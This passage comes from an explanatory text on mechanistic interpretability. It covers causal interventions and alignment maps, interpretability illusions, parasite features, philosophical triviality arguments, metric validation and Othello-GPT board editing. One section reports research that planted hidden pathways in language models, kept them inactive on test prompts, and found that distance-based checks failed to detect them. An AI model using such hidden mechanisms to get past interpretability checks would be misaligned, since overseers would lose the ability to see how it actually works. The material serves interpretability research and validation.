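Most of the MLP direction's effect came from a part of it that no later layer can read, and swapping the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right name. A direction with a stronger effect existed even after the MLP's weights were replaced with random numbers, although training could not have put a variable for name position there. The residual stream direction passed the same checks. The heads already known to produce the position signal write to it, and it lies close to the direction that the copying heads are most sensitive to (a cosine of 0.78).

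If swapping activations along one direction has a larger effect than swapping the whole activation, the intervention may be creating the connection it seems to find. But this comparison does not reliably distinguish created connections from genuine ones. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that the direction Makelov and colleagues regard as genuine also has a larger effect than swapping the whole residual stream.

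Dormant routes may also explain why edits like the one that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin can work in layers that do not seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues show that these edits are approximately equivalent to interventions on a single direction. An edit may therefore work by opening a dormant route, without replacing anything stored in the layer.

### Whether these cases are illusions

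Makelov and colleagues call such results interpretability illusions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Activations vary along many directions, and training does not force all that variation into directions that affect the next layer. A real representation spread over many neurons will therefore usually have a disconnected part, and finding one does not show that anything is wrong.

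They apply the test to the third unit of the small network, which both sides agree carries the signal. The output depends only on the projection of the hidden values onto (0, 2, 1), so most of the third unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), counts as disconnected. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along this remainder raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the genuine direction fails the test.

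This result depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. If we stretch it back to length one, the swap gives 5 and the genuine direction passes. But the false direction then passes too, because its remainder also lies along (0, 2, 1). Without stretching, the false direction gives 2.6, which is closer to 5 than the genuine direction's result. Either way, the test cannot distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues note that rotating the network's hidden layer would exchange the roles of the genuine and false directions. They argue that a similar rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix the MLP's activations with those of the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model.

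The other disagreement is about the strength of the evidence. Wu and colleagues regard a swap that changes 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything, since GPT-2 gets over 90% of these sentences right. They also object to measuring the fall in preference, because a model that moves from 50.5% to 50.25% confidence has lost half its preference without changing its answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended this measure because several components usually contribute to the same behavior, so three components that each removed half the preference would together reverse the answer. The objection to their experiment on facts is harder to answer, because they trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so it could have learned nothing more general than "give the source's answer".

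Wu and colleagues are right that a disconnected part is not enough to discredit a direction, but this doesn't explain why swapping the whole MLP activation failed to weaken the model's preference. Makelov and colleagues consider whether the MLP holds two copies of the position signal whose effects normally cancel. They find this implausible because nearly every MLP between the heads that write a signal and the heads that read it would need such a pair. Even if the MLP did hold both copies, it would make no overall contribution to the model's ordinary choice of name.

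### Harmless and harmful departures from normal activations

The dormant route in these examples becomes active because the swap produces an unusual state. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that such states are common. Suppose the natural activations for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. Grant, Han and colleagues measured such departures in a language model under three kinds of intervention: adding the average difference between two classes, rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder, and distributed alignment search.

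Some departures are harmless because the later layers don't respond to them. If those layers use only the sign of a coordinate, changing its value from 1 to 3 makes no difference to the output, even if 3 never occurs together with the other activations. Others are what Grant and colleagues call *pernicious*, because they activate hidden pathways. In one of their examples, a network answers "A" if any of three hidden units is active. The third unit computes

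$$\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

and is 0 on all the natural inputs. One natural state for class B is (0, 0, 1, 0). Adding the average difference between the two classes turns it into (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network answers "A", as the experimenter hoped. But the two units that recognise natural A inputs are both inactive, and the answer comes entirely from the third.

A hidden pathway can also have effects that go unnoticed until the context changes. In an extended version of this network, the same altered state gives "A" in some contexts and an unrelated third answer in others, including contexts where the unaltered network would not give that answer. If only the first contexts were tested, the intervention would seem to have no unintended effects.

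Whether a departure is harmful depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support. The third unit is as good as the others for making the model answer "A", but it is a problem for someone who wants to know how the model recognises A.

Grant and colleagues reduced how far swapped states depart from natural ones by adding a penalty to distributed alignment search. The penalty discourages states far from the average of natural states that have the intended values. In a language model with seven billion parameters, a light penalty brought the swapped states closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy. Grant and colleagues caution that the penalty lowers the risk of hidden pathways but does not remove it.

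Measuring that risk requires knowing which interventions used a hidden pathway. To find this out, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models' behaviour did not change. After a successful swap, Liu and Chen switched the pathways off to see whether the swap had depended on them.

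When the model had to choose "he" or "she", distributed alignment search made 81% to 100% of its successful swaps mainly through the planted pathways, for three of the four kinds of pathway planted. The search is optimized only to produce the predicted answer, so it uses whichever pathway does that more easily. In a verb agreement task, where the natural signal is stronger, the share for the same kinds of pathway was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 47% to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B.

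In the pronoun task, using a swap's distance from the natural activations to detect planted pathways was worse than guessing. Two common distance measures ranked a swap that depended on a planted pathway as more abnormal than a genuine one only 21% to 46% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Liu and Chen suggest that a hidden pathway may need only a small change to the activations, while a genuine change of answer often takes a larger one. Penalizing abnormal activity in the later layers worked better. In GPT-2's pronoun task, it cut the share of successes that depended mainly on planted pathways from nearly all to under 5%.

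### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a swap can create a false connection without a dormant direction, by joining two unrelated directions that are both active in ordinary use.

A "feature" here is a variable in an algorithm. Its *input-side component* is the rule by which inputs set its value, and its *output-side component* is the rule by which its value affects the output. In a network, a *discriminative direction* can imitate the input-side component, because a threshold along it separates inputs with the property from those without it. A *steering direction* can imitate the output-side component, because moving the activations far enough along it produces the output the experimenter wants. An alignment map finds a *parasite feature* when it links these two directions even though they are causally independent in the network.

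Their main example is an absurd grammar rule in which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject takes a plural one, as in "The woman next to the counter are". A competent English model represents the subject's gender, which it needs for pronouns, and has a direction that controls whether the verb is singular or plural, but it does not use gender to choose the verb form.

A state of two numbers, $(d, s)$, is enough to show how a swap can connect them. The first number, $d$, marks the subject's gender, −1 for masculine and 1 for feminine. The later layers read only $s$ and produce a singular verb if $s$ is negative and a plural verb if positive. All the subjects are singular, so without intervention the state is (−1, −1) for masculine subjects and (1, −1) for feminine ones.

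Suppose an alignment map describes these states by $d$ and the difference $s - d$ instead of by $d$ and $s$, which loses no information. For a masculine sentence, $d = -1$ and $s - d = 0$. If we replace its $d$ with the value from a feminine sentence, $d = 1$, and hold $s - d$ at 0, then $s$ must also become 1. The swap moves the state from (−1, −1) to (1, 1), and the verb becomes plural.

| Sentence | State | Verb from the network | Verb under the absurd rule |
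|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine, with $d$ from a feminine source | (1, 1) | Plural | Plural |
| Feminine, with $d$ from a masculine source | (−1, −3) | Singular | Singular |
| Masculine, untouched | (−1, −1) | Singular | Singular |
| Feminine, untouched | (1, −1) | Singular | Plural |

Every swap between the genders gives the verb that the absurd rule predicts. The untouched feminine sentence shows that the link is false, because its subject is feminine but its verb is still singular. The swaps would succeed even if $d$ were a neuron added to a finished model without any outgoing connections, which could not affect anything the model ordinarily does.

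### Why the false connection is easy to make

In general, a swap of this kind reads the difference between source and base along one direction, $r$, and writes it along another, $w$:

$$h' = h_b + \big(r^\top (h_s - h_b)\big)\,w$$

In the example, $r = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$. Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable $r$ and $w$ exist if the output has a steering direction, the input property has a discriminative direction, and the inputs are separated well enough. Inputs are separated well enough when those of the same class lie close together along the discriminative direction, compared with their distance from the thresholds at which the output changes.

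When the two directions are perpendicular, the map constructed in the proof reads along the discriminative direction, $\psi_D$, and writes along $\psi_D + \lambda\psi_S$, where $\psi_S$ is the steering direction. The number $\lambda$ sets how strongly the difference in the input property affects the output. It has to be large enough for a swap between classes to move even the most distant state across the threshold. But $\lambda$ also multiplies the small differences within a class, so it has to be small enough that swaps within a class never change the output. The third assumption guarantees that some value of $\lambda$ satisfies both conditions. The assumptions don't require the network to connect the two directions.

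For swaps within a class, the proof shows only that the output stays the same. This matches the algorithm if the network already gives the algorithm's answers without intervention, which the three assumptions do not require. The absurd grammar rule fails this condition, as the untouched feminine sentence shows, so a full set of comparisons would reject the rule. The theorem is more worrying when an algorithm gives all the right answers by a method the network does not use.

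Standard distributed alignment search is more restricted, because it reads and writes along the same direction of length one. In the two-number example, swapping along $(1, 1)/\sqrt 2$ would move the masculine state only to (0, 0), on the border between singular and plural. But if the genders had the values −3 and 3, the same swap would move (−3, −1) to (0, 2), and the verb would be plural. Sutter and colleagues prove a second theorem for these restricted maps. It requires the classes to be much further apart along the discriminative direction, because a rotation cannot amplify the difference.

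### Gender and verb number in Pythia

To find out whether real models have the required geometry, the experimenters trained maps for the absurd grammar rule on Pythia-1B, an open model with one billion parameters. The maps were slightly more flexible than those in standard distributed alignment search. Each map rotates the activation vector and then applies an invertible linear transformation to the first two coordinates. The experimenters swapped only the first of the two. They trained on 400 pairs of sentences and tested on 50 others.

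Replacing the value for a masculine subject with the value for a feminine one made plural verbs much more likely relative to singular ones. The effect was strongest in layer 4. Standard distributed alignment search had a weaker and less consistent effect. In Qwen2-1.5B, the flexible map typically multiplied the odds of the predicted verb by about 17 in its best layer, while the standard method multiplied them by about 8. In GPT-2 Medium, both reached about 12, so restricting the map to a rotation, as the standard method does, does not reliably prevent an intervention from creating the connection it seems to find.

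Another experiment used Llama-3.1-8B and sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding," whose sentiment the model should judge from the adjectives. The researchers trained a map to link entertainment with positive sentiment and food with negative sentiment. Swaps between the two topics then made the intended label about 37 times more likely relative to the other label. But swaps within a topic also shifted the answer, so this map matched its target algorithm less closely than the theorem allows.

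### The landscape diagnostic

A researcher could dismiss this result at once, because nobody would seriously propose that gender determines whether an English verb is singular or plural. For more plausible hypotheses, Sutter and colleagues suggest looking at the geometry. They treat the two transformed coordinates as a plane and lay a grid of points over it. For each point, they pick a random test prompt, move its activations to that point, and record how the output changes. They then plot where the unaltered prompts lie on the same plane.

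For the absurd rule, the masculine and feminine prompts formed separate clusters along one diagonal, and the outputs changed from singular to plural along the other. Both clusters lay where moving a prompt caused no noticeable change. The two-number example has the same layout. Gender separates the natural states from left to right, but the verb changes only from bottom to top.

In the same plot for real number agreement, where "keys" should take "are", the singular and plural prompts each lay in the region that produces the matching verb form. One direction could therefore both separate the inputs and change the output. This contrast makes it less likely that the plotting method produced the perpendicular pattern.

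The plot also shows the effect of swapping both coordinates. In the two-number example, giving a masculine sentence both numbers from a feminine one produces (1, −1), and the verb stays singular. The swap changes the verb only when it transfers one coordinate without the other. If the plane held a variable that set the verb, moving a prompt to the other cluster should change its verb.

### The carried 1 in Llama

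Adding two-digit numbers is a more realistic test. A plausible algorithm adds the ones digits, records whether there is a 1 to carry, and adds any carry to the tens digits. There is a carry in 27 + 64, which equals 91, but not in 18 + 11. If an experimenter replaces the carry in the first sum with its value from the second, the model should answer 81. Standard distributed alignment search had done poorly at finding the carry variable in Llama-3.1-8B.

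With the more flexible map, Sutter and colleagues could control the tens digit reliably, most successfully in layer 20. But the landscape had the same pattern as for the absurd grammar rule. Sums with and without a carry formed separate clusters, and both clusters lay in the region where the answer did not change. The regions where the answer rose or fell by 10 lay to either side, along the perpendicular direction. Without seeing the landscape, a researcher might reasonably have concluded that the model stores the carry in layer 20 in a form that the standard method is too limited to find.

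They then removed the two-dimensional parasite subspace. Llama's accuracy on these sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. When they removed random two-dimensional subspaces instead, its accuracy averaged 99.12%, with a spread of 0.13 points over ten trials. The parasite subspace therefore mattered slightly more than a typical random one, but a model that relied on it for carrying should have got many more sums wrong.

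Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that, because of self-repair, a small fall in accuracy does not prove that the model does not normally use the subspace. The result also does not show that Llama has no carry variable. The model may represent the carry in another layer, or in a form that no linear map can isolate.

In a further experiment, the same kind of map was trained to make a carry change the answer by some other amount. This worked for every number from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6% accuracy, even though no sensible method of addition would make a carry worth 7, for example. The result removes most of the reason to believe in the connection between the carry and 10, since the map would probably have succeeded either way, but it does not prove that the connection is false.

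The case against the carry variable in this subspace therefore rests on the geometry, the ablation and these absurd alternatives together. The definition of a parasite feature is not enough by itself, because it requires the two directions to be causally independent, a notion that Sutter and colleagues leave partly informal. Gender and verb number are clearly separate in English, but a carry and a change of 10 are closely related in arithmetic, so their independence has to be shown inside the model.

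### Checks on a successful swap

Which check is useful depends on the hypothesis. The model's behaviour on unmodified inputs rules out the absurd grammar rule, but it cannot rule out the carry, because the model adds correctly whether or not it uses one. Ablation can test whether addition depends on the supposed carry. It is no use for testing the absurd rule, because the model doesn't follow that rule in the first place, so there is no correct performance to disrupt.

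The landscape is informative in both cases, but it is easiest to read when a variable has two values and the map reduces it to a plane. A variable with many values may need more dimensions than an experimenter can plot. The experimenter can still move prompts between the natural clusters in the whole subspace and see whether the output changes accordingly.

To detect hidden pathways, Liu and Chen propose repeating a successful swap while keeping each MLP neuron in the later layers within the range it has on ordinary inputs with the same answer. If the swap then fails, it probably depended on activity that does not normally accompany that answer. The test identified the planted pathways well when individual neurons left their usual range, but it was unreliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only their combination was abnormal.

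In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful swaps by standard methods appeared to depend on neurons outside their usual range. The exception was a form of distributed alignment search that could not use the most obvious directions. In Qwen2.5-7B's verb agreement task, about 30% of its successes looked suspicious when it was barred from only a few of those directions. These results suggest that the most visible kind of hidden pathway is rare in ordinary experiments. They provide little evidence about the less visible kind, because the same measure detected at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which every neuron stayed within its range. The measure might also miss parasite features, since their steering directions can be active in normal use.

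The most direct evidence comes from tracing the natural pathway. For a carry variable, a researcher would look for the components that set its value when the ones digits add up to more than 9, and for those that use the value to choose the tens digit. She would then check that this pathway operates when the model adds two numbers without any swap. Makelov and colleagues were able to do something similar for their residual stream direction because other researchers had already worked out which heads in GPT-2 write the position signal and which ones read it. Nobody has yet mapped the components in that detail for most behaviours of larger models.

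## How freely a network may be matched to an algorithm

Whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which alignment maps a researcher allows. In the trained same-or-different network, the algorithm's variables showed up along rotated directions but not in groups of whole neurons. A researcher who allows more flexible maps will find more algorithms. If researchers allow every map, every network may implement every algorithm, and saying that a network implements one would then be meaningless. Philosophers had this worry about computation in general long before it came up for neural networks.

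### The triviality arguments

Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that if any mapping from physical states to computational states is allowed, almost any object implements any computation. Suppose a program goes through the states P, Q, P and R, and a stone warming in the sun passes through 10, 11, 12 and 13 degrees. If we count 10 and 12 degrees as P, 11 as Q and 13 as R, the stone has gone through the program's states in the right order. A psychologist who says that a child's brain runs this program then seems to be saying only something that is also true of the stone.

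David Chalmers replied in 1996 that, beyond matching the actual sequence of states, the mapping must hold for what the system would have done given other inputs. If a different input would have taken the program from Q to a fourth state, S, the stone must have a matching disposition, and nothing about warming in the sun provides one. Chalmers also required each state to be a list of components. Each component must correspond to its own part of the physical system, and the parts must affect one another as the components do. The stone's temperature is a single quantity, so it has no separate parts to match the components.

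Geiger and colleagues offer causal abstraction as a precise version of this reply. It requires a network and an algorithm to respond alike to matching interventions. Chalmers's conditions exclude the stone because it has so little structure, but a neural network has thousands of parts that respond to every change of input. Whether it matches an algorithm therefore depends heavily on how freely we may redescribe it.

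Their own example is a second circuit for the same-or-different task. The usual circuit computes the relation in the first pair ($B_1$) and in the second pair ($B_2$), then compares them. The second circuit computes the relation in the first pair, $D_1$, but never uses it. Another gate, $D_2$, computes the final answer directly from the four inputs, and the output copies $D_2$. No gate computes the relation in the second pair, but we can *define* $B_2$ as 1 when $D_1$ and $D_2$ match and 0 otherwise, and this gives the right value on every input.

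To set $B_1$ to 0 under this description, we have to force $D_1$ to 0 and rewire $D_2$ to give 1 whenever the objects in the second pair differ. If such operations count as interventions, the second circuit responds to all of them as the first does. But if an intervention may only change a gate's value, the two circuits respond differently, because changing $D_1$ has no effect on the second circuit's output.

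### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a far more general result. Suppose the alignment map can be any reversible function that gives the activation vectors of a layer new coordinates. Then any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network, for swaps of values that inputs can produce, under five assumptions:

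- The possible inputs are countable, so one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation vector that would produce it.
- The network is large enough to give every variable of the algorithm its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
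- The network gives the right answer to every input.

These conditions are mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that an untrained transformer almost certainly satisfies the second, if its numbers have unlimited precision. The third can fail in language models with large vocabularies, but it rarely seems to.

The proof in effect builds a look-up table into the map. Suppose a network for the same-or-different task has different activations for each of its 16 inputs, which we number from 0 to 15. The map first gives every activation vector new coordinates, any one of which is enough to identify the input. For input 13, we can think of every coordinate as holding the number 13. We can then work out any variable of any algorithm from any one coordinate.

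Suppose a researcher swaps the coordinate for $B_2$ from input 7 into a run on input 13. The result has 7 in one coordinate and 13 in all the others. No input produces this combination, so the map can send it back to any unused activation vector. The proof uses one that makes the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. There is always a definite prediction because the combination identifies both inputs, and the third assumption guarantees that a suitable vector exists. In every such swap, the map therefore determines the answer and the network only outputs it.

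A map can exist without anyone being able to find it, so Sutter and colleagues also trained flexible maps on real models. The maps were reversible neural networks, and the models were language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John at the store. The algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the giver was named first or second.

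Only the two largest models learn this task. Yet swaps gave the predicted name 100% of the time in models of every size when their weights were still random. The 410-million-parameter model began to get the sentences right only after about 3,000 training steps, but a map with eight layers scored close to 100% at every stage of training.

An untrained model can get a perfect score even though it breaks the fifth assumption, because the score covers only runs with a swap. When the source and the base are different sentences, the swap creates a new state, and a suitable map can make that state produce the right name. If both are the same sentence, the swap changes nothing, so the model's output is still a guess. Comparing the score with the model's accuracy on untouched inputs would identify the untrained models.

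In the trained same-or-different network, rotations can swap the two relations in the first layer but not in the third. Flexible maps swapped them almost perfectly in all three layers, so they don't help find where the network keeps a variable.

In practice, the maps were far less free than the theorem allows. For the algorithm that stores the identity of the first object, a flexible map scored near the 50% expected by chance. It could not fit its 1.28 million training swaps, but when trained on only 1,000, it scored over 99% on those.

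### Several explanations for one network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* tested networks that computed simple Boolean functions and were small enough for every candidate explanation to be checked. The explanation was not unique at any step. Different parts of a network could reproduce its behaviour, and one part could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could match the same network, and one algorithm could match different subspaces of it.

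Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Two descriptions of the same-or-different network, one with variables for both relations and one with a variable for only the first, can both be correct, because the second leaves out a detail. If one variable matches two subspaces, that may only mean that the network keeps two copies. The ambiguity is a problem when the explanations conflict. Only one of the two circuits above computes the relation in the second pair, so if both fit a network equally well, the tests don't show whether anything in the network represents that relation.

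### Allowing only linear maps

Most researchers allow only linear maps, and usually only rotations. This excludes the look-up table in the proof, since a rotation cannot treat each combination of coordinates separately. There is also reason to expect networks to use linear codes, because each layer begins by multiplying its input by a matrix and can therefore easily read whatever is linearly encoded.

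Geiger and colleagues list studies that found linear structures for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, truthfulness and syntax, among other things. But the researchers assumed that any such structures would be linear, so their results reveal little about what else the networks contain. In the Pythia experiments, the scores of linear maps rose roughly in step with the 410-million-parameter model's own accuracy as it trained, while the eight-layer maps scored near 100% throughout. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive, but admit that they cannot turn the intuition into an argument. The linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may have been doing part of the task.

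The clearest counterexample comes from small recurrent networks that Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained to repeat sequences of symbols. Each symbol has its own direction, and its position in the sequence determines its size along that direction. If the first symbol has size 1, the second 0.1 and the third 0.01, the network stores the sequence A, B, A as 1.01 along the direction for A and 0.1 along the direction for B. Reading a later symbol requires peeling off the larger ones first, so Csordás and colleagues called these "onion" representations. No subspace holds the third symbol alone, because all three positions share the same directions. Someone who allowed only linear maps would wrongly conclude that the network has no variable for the third symbol.

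It is less clear whether large language models also store causal variables non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues knew of no case in which a pretrained one does, whereas Sutter and colleagues, in their later work on parasite features, describe growing evidence for non-linear encoding. They disagree partly about what counts as non-linear. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix, and Sutter and colleagues treat such shapes as evidence against linearity. Geiger and colleagues class the weekday circle as linear but multi-dimensional, because a circle lies in a plane and a linear map can swap the whole plane.

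A code can also look non-linear because researchers are probing for the wrong variable. Probes of Othello-GPT, a network trained on lists of Othello moves, at first seemed to need a non-linear rule to tell black pieces from white ones. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that linear probes worked well when trained to classify each piece as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent.

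Linear maps can therefore miss a variable that a network uses and, as parasite features show, find one that it doesn't use.

### Preferring simple maps and simple algorithms

A researcher could penalise complex maps instead of forbidding all non-linear ones. Sutter and colleagues regard the problem with alignment maps as the same one that arose for probes. Researchers proposed weighing a probe's accuracy against its complexity and checking how well it can memorise arbitrary labels, but they never settled on one solution.

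Their data suggest that penalizing complex maps would be useful. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only late in training, while maps with eight layers did so from the start. The simplest map that succeeds is therefore much simpler for the trained model than for the untrained one. But this only compares models, and nobody has a principled cut-off for judging a single one. A strict penalty would also count against the onion code, which is awkward to describe even though the recurrent networks can evidently decode it.

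Any penalty for complexity has to cover both the algorithm and the map between it and the network, because a researcher can always make the algorithm look simple by moving computation into the map. Geiger and colleagues give some reason to favour simple algorithms. Networks tend to learn solutions that compress their training data, and general methods seem to gradually replace memorised answers as a network begins to generalise. But this is only a tendency, and if a network relies on many special cases, a preference for simplicity will lead the researcher to a simpler algorithm than the one the network uses.

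### New inputs

The map in the proof is defined one input at a time, so it does not cover inputs that weren't used to build it. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting. Whether testing on new inputs solves the problem depends on how new they are. The untrained Pythia models got their perfect scores on new sentences, but the names in those sentences had also appeared in the training sentences.

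When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, even a complex map failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the complex map scored perfectly and the linear one did reasonably well. Although it covers only one task and one model, this is the strongest result in favour of any of the restrictions, because it separates a model that has learned the task from one that hasn't without forbidding non-linear codes.

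This kind of test can also reject a correct description. A network might use a variable for common names and something else for rare ones. A map that fails on the rare names would then still be right about the common ones, and the failure would show only that the variable has a narrow range. Success on new inputs doesn't prove that the network uses the variable either. The absurd rule linking a subject's gender to the verb's number held up on new sentences because English sentences in general have the geometry that the rule relies on.

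### Explanation and prediction

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. If a map gives a researcher full control over a network in terms of an algorithm's variables, they are willing to say that the network implements the algorithm, however contrived the map is. But they think the contrived cases lack explanatory value.

They argue that we usually see a small sample of what a system does and want to predict what it will do next, including after further training, on tasks that nobody has fully defined. We almost never want to explain just a fixed list of inputs and outputs. Suppose a child can do the same-or-different task with shapes and faces by judging each pair and comparing the judgements. She should then be able to do it with arrows as soon as she can tell an up arrow from a down arrow. We would have no reason to expect this if she used a look-up table for shapes and faces. To support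 such predictions, the algorithm has to run on states that are native to the system, so that new inputs set them correctly.

Researchers can go beyond testing whether the map's swaps keep working on new inputs and test whether knowing the algorithm helps them predict the network's own successes and failures. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jing Huang and others in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how models would behave on variants of a task, such as judging whether a price lies between two numbers when the currency changes.

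The appeal to prediction rules out maps that someone could build only by already knowing all the answers, but it leaves no single standard for choosing a map. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restriction on maps to differ between brains and artificial networks, and between kinds of task. The appeal to prediction may also undervalue an accurate account of a narrow mechanism that predicts nothing new. Anyone who thinks there is a plain fact about which algorithm a network runs will find this approach unsatisfying.

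Other philosophers would allow only mappings that respect natural divisions in the system, or would first determine what its states represent and use that to choose among mappings. The second proposal is circular if causal role is supposed to determine what the states represent.

### Checking the measures on systems with known structure

Testing whether a measure picks out the right description requires systems whose structure is known. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) assembled ten such systems in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*. Each combines a detailed simulation with an accepted higher-level description and a hand-made map between them. They include a gas of colliding particles with its gas law, a processor described both as transistors and as logic gates, and a transformer compiled from a short sorting program, so the purpose of its weights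 is known. The researchers also made invalid versions by altering the simulation, the description or the map. They then tested more than thirty measures against the criterion that valid descriptions should get an error of at most 0.10 and invalid ones at least 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Measures that compare outputs, sensitivity to inputs or decodable information did not reliably separate the two groups. Measures based on causal abstraction did best, but some did better than others. In six further tests, the researchers planted a subtle fault in each description, and one of these measures, interchange intervention accuracy, detected only two of the faults.

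For example, interchange intervention accuracy missed a fault in the description of a system that doubles its input and adds 3. The faulty description triples the input, takes two thirds of the result, and adds 3. If we swap the intermediate value from input 5 into a run on input 4, both give 13. The intermediate values differ (10 in the system, 15 in the description), but interchange intervention accuracy depends only on the final output.

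The measure that passed all six tests is the researchers' own *causal abstraction error*. It averages the mismatch between the two sides of the condition for causal abstraction over many interventions:

$$\mathrm{CAE} = \mathbb E_{i}\Big[D\big(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal H_{\omega(i)}),\ \tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal N_i))\big)\Big]$$

Here $D$ measures how far apart the two results are. The measure can compare intermediate variables as well as outputs, and it changes several variables at once. It also disturbs the parts of the system that the description omits, to check that they are irrelevant. In one test, the output had a hidden backup that switched on only when two omitted variables differed, which never happened in ordinary runs. Versions of the measure that did not disturb the omitted parts could not detect the backup.

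For most of the systems, about 30 interventions were enough to expose an invalid description. Rare errors take more. One faulty description of the sorting program was wrong only when the smallest item came first, and exposing it took about 2.5 times as many interventions as there were items in the list. At that rate, an error on one input in a thousand would take about 2,500 interventions to expose. The number needed did not depend on the size of the network.

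The result is encouraging for causal abstraction, but the same researchers designed both the faults and the measure that detected all of them. Only two of the ten systems have omitted parts to disturb, so most of the evidence for disturbing such parts comes from tests built to require that step.

The study also takes the map as given. The description that triples its input is wrong only because the map equates the description's intermediate value with the system's. Under a map that multiplies the system's value by 1.5, the description would be correct. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that someone could make a map complicated enough to pass their measure. Nobody supplies the map for a trained network, so a researcher has to decide which maps are acceptable before the measure is useful.

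## From causal role to content and error

Several contents may fit a structure's causal role, even after a researcher has chosen an acceptable map and shown which inputs set the structure and which outputs it changes. Philosophers usually illustrate this with a frog. Certain cells in its visual system fire when something small and dark moves past, and their firing makes the frog snap. In a pond the thing is usually a fly, but the frog will also snap at a lead pellet. The cells could therefore represent either a fly or a small dark moving thing.

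An experimenter can roll pellets past the frog and show that the cells do not distinguish them from flies. Someone who thinks the cells represent "small dark moving thing" can cite this as evidence, but someone who favours "fly" can reply that the frog mistook the pellet for a fly. The two sides can agree on every causal fact about the frog and still disagree about whether it made a mistake.

Landau and Keren trace the general problem to Jerry Fodor, who called it the disjunction problem. If a horse in poor light triggers the state that dogs usually trigger, we want to say that the state represents a dog and is wrong this time. But if a state represents whatever causes it, this one represents "a dog, or a horse in poor light" and can never be wrong.

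### Narrow and wide roles

The choice of content also depends on how far the causal role extends. A *narrow* role stops at the system's boundary. For a language model, it runs from the input tokens to the output probabilities. A *wide* role also includes causes and effects outside the system, such as what led people to write those tokens and the effects of the model's answers.

In the circuit for the same-or-different task, the narrow role of the variable $B_2$ does not fully determine what it represents. According to Geiger and colleagues, $B_2$ can represent that two faces have the same expression, but this depends on their assumption that the circuit's inputs already represent faces. If we connected the same circuit to an arrow detector, $B_2$ would represent that two arrows point the same way, even though nothing between the inputs and the output had changed.

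Hilary Putnam made a similar point about people. He imagined a planet where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but is a different substance. Someone there could have the same internal organisation as a person on Earth, yet her word "water" would refer to that liquid. Some philosophers reply that the two people still share another kind of content, called narrow content.

Nearly all the experiments on language models test narrow roles, because they begin with a text or an activation vector and end with the model's output. They can show that a structure functions as a record of which country a city is in. To say that the record is about the actual city, one also has to appeal to how the city's name got into the training data.

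### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT is a good test of how far interventions can narrow the choice between rival contents, because Othello is simple enough for us to list them. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the mover's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

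In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer to continue lists of moves. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 games by serious players. The first version's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time and the second's 5.17%, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To check for memorisation, they trained a further version without any games that opened on the square C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its top prediction on ordinary games was illegal 0.02% of the time.

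Nonlinear probes recovered the board from the trained network with an error rate of 1.7%. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of the time on an untrained network, and linear probes on the trained network were wrong at least 20% of the time.

To find out whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues edited it. They chose a square and used gradient descent to adjust the activation vector at the last move until the probe's output matched the state they wanted. Editing one layer was not enough. In one example, the next layer changed the disc back, probably because it still received unedited information about the game. So they repeated the edit at every later layer, and editing five layers worked best.

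For each edited board with $N$ legal moves, they took the network's top $N$ predictions and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves missed. Over 1,000 edited positions, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. For another 1,000 edits, which produced boards that no legal game can reach, the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59. The network cannot have learned from examples which moves are legal on such boards, so this is strong evidence that its later layers compute legal moves from the state of the squares.

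### "Black or white" and "mine or yours"

The table compares these probes for black and white with the linear probes for "mine" (the player about to move) and "yours" (the opponent) from *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023). Each figure is the share of squares that a probe got right.

| Probe | Earliest layer | Best layer |
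|---|---|---|
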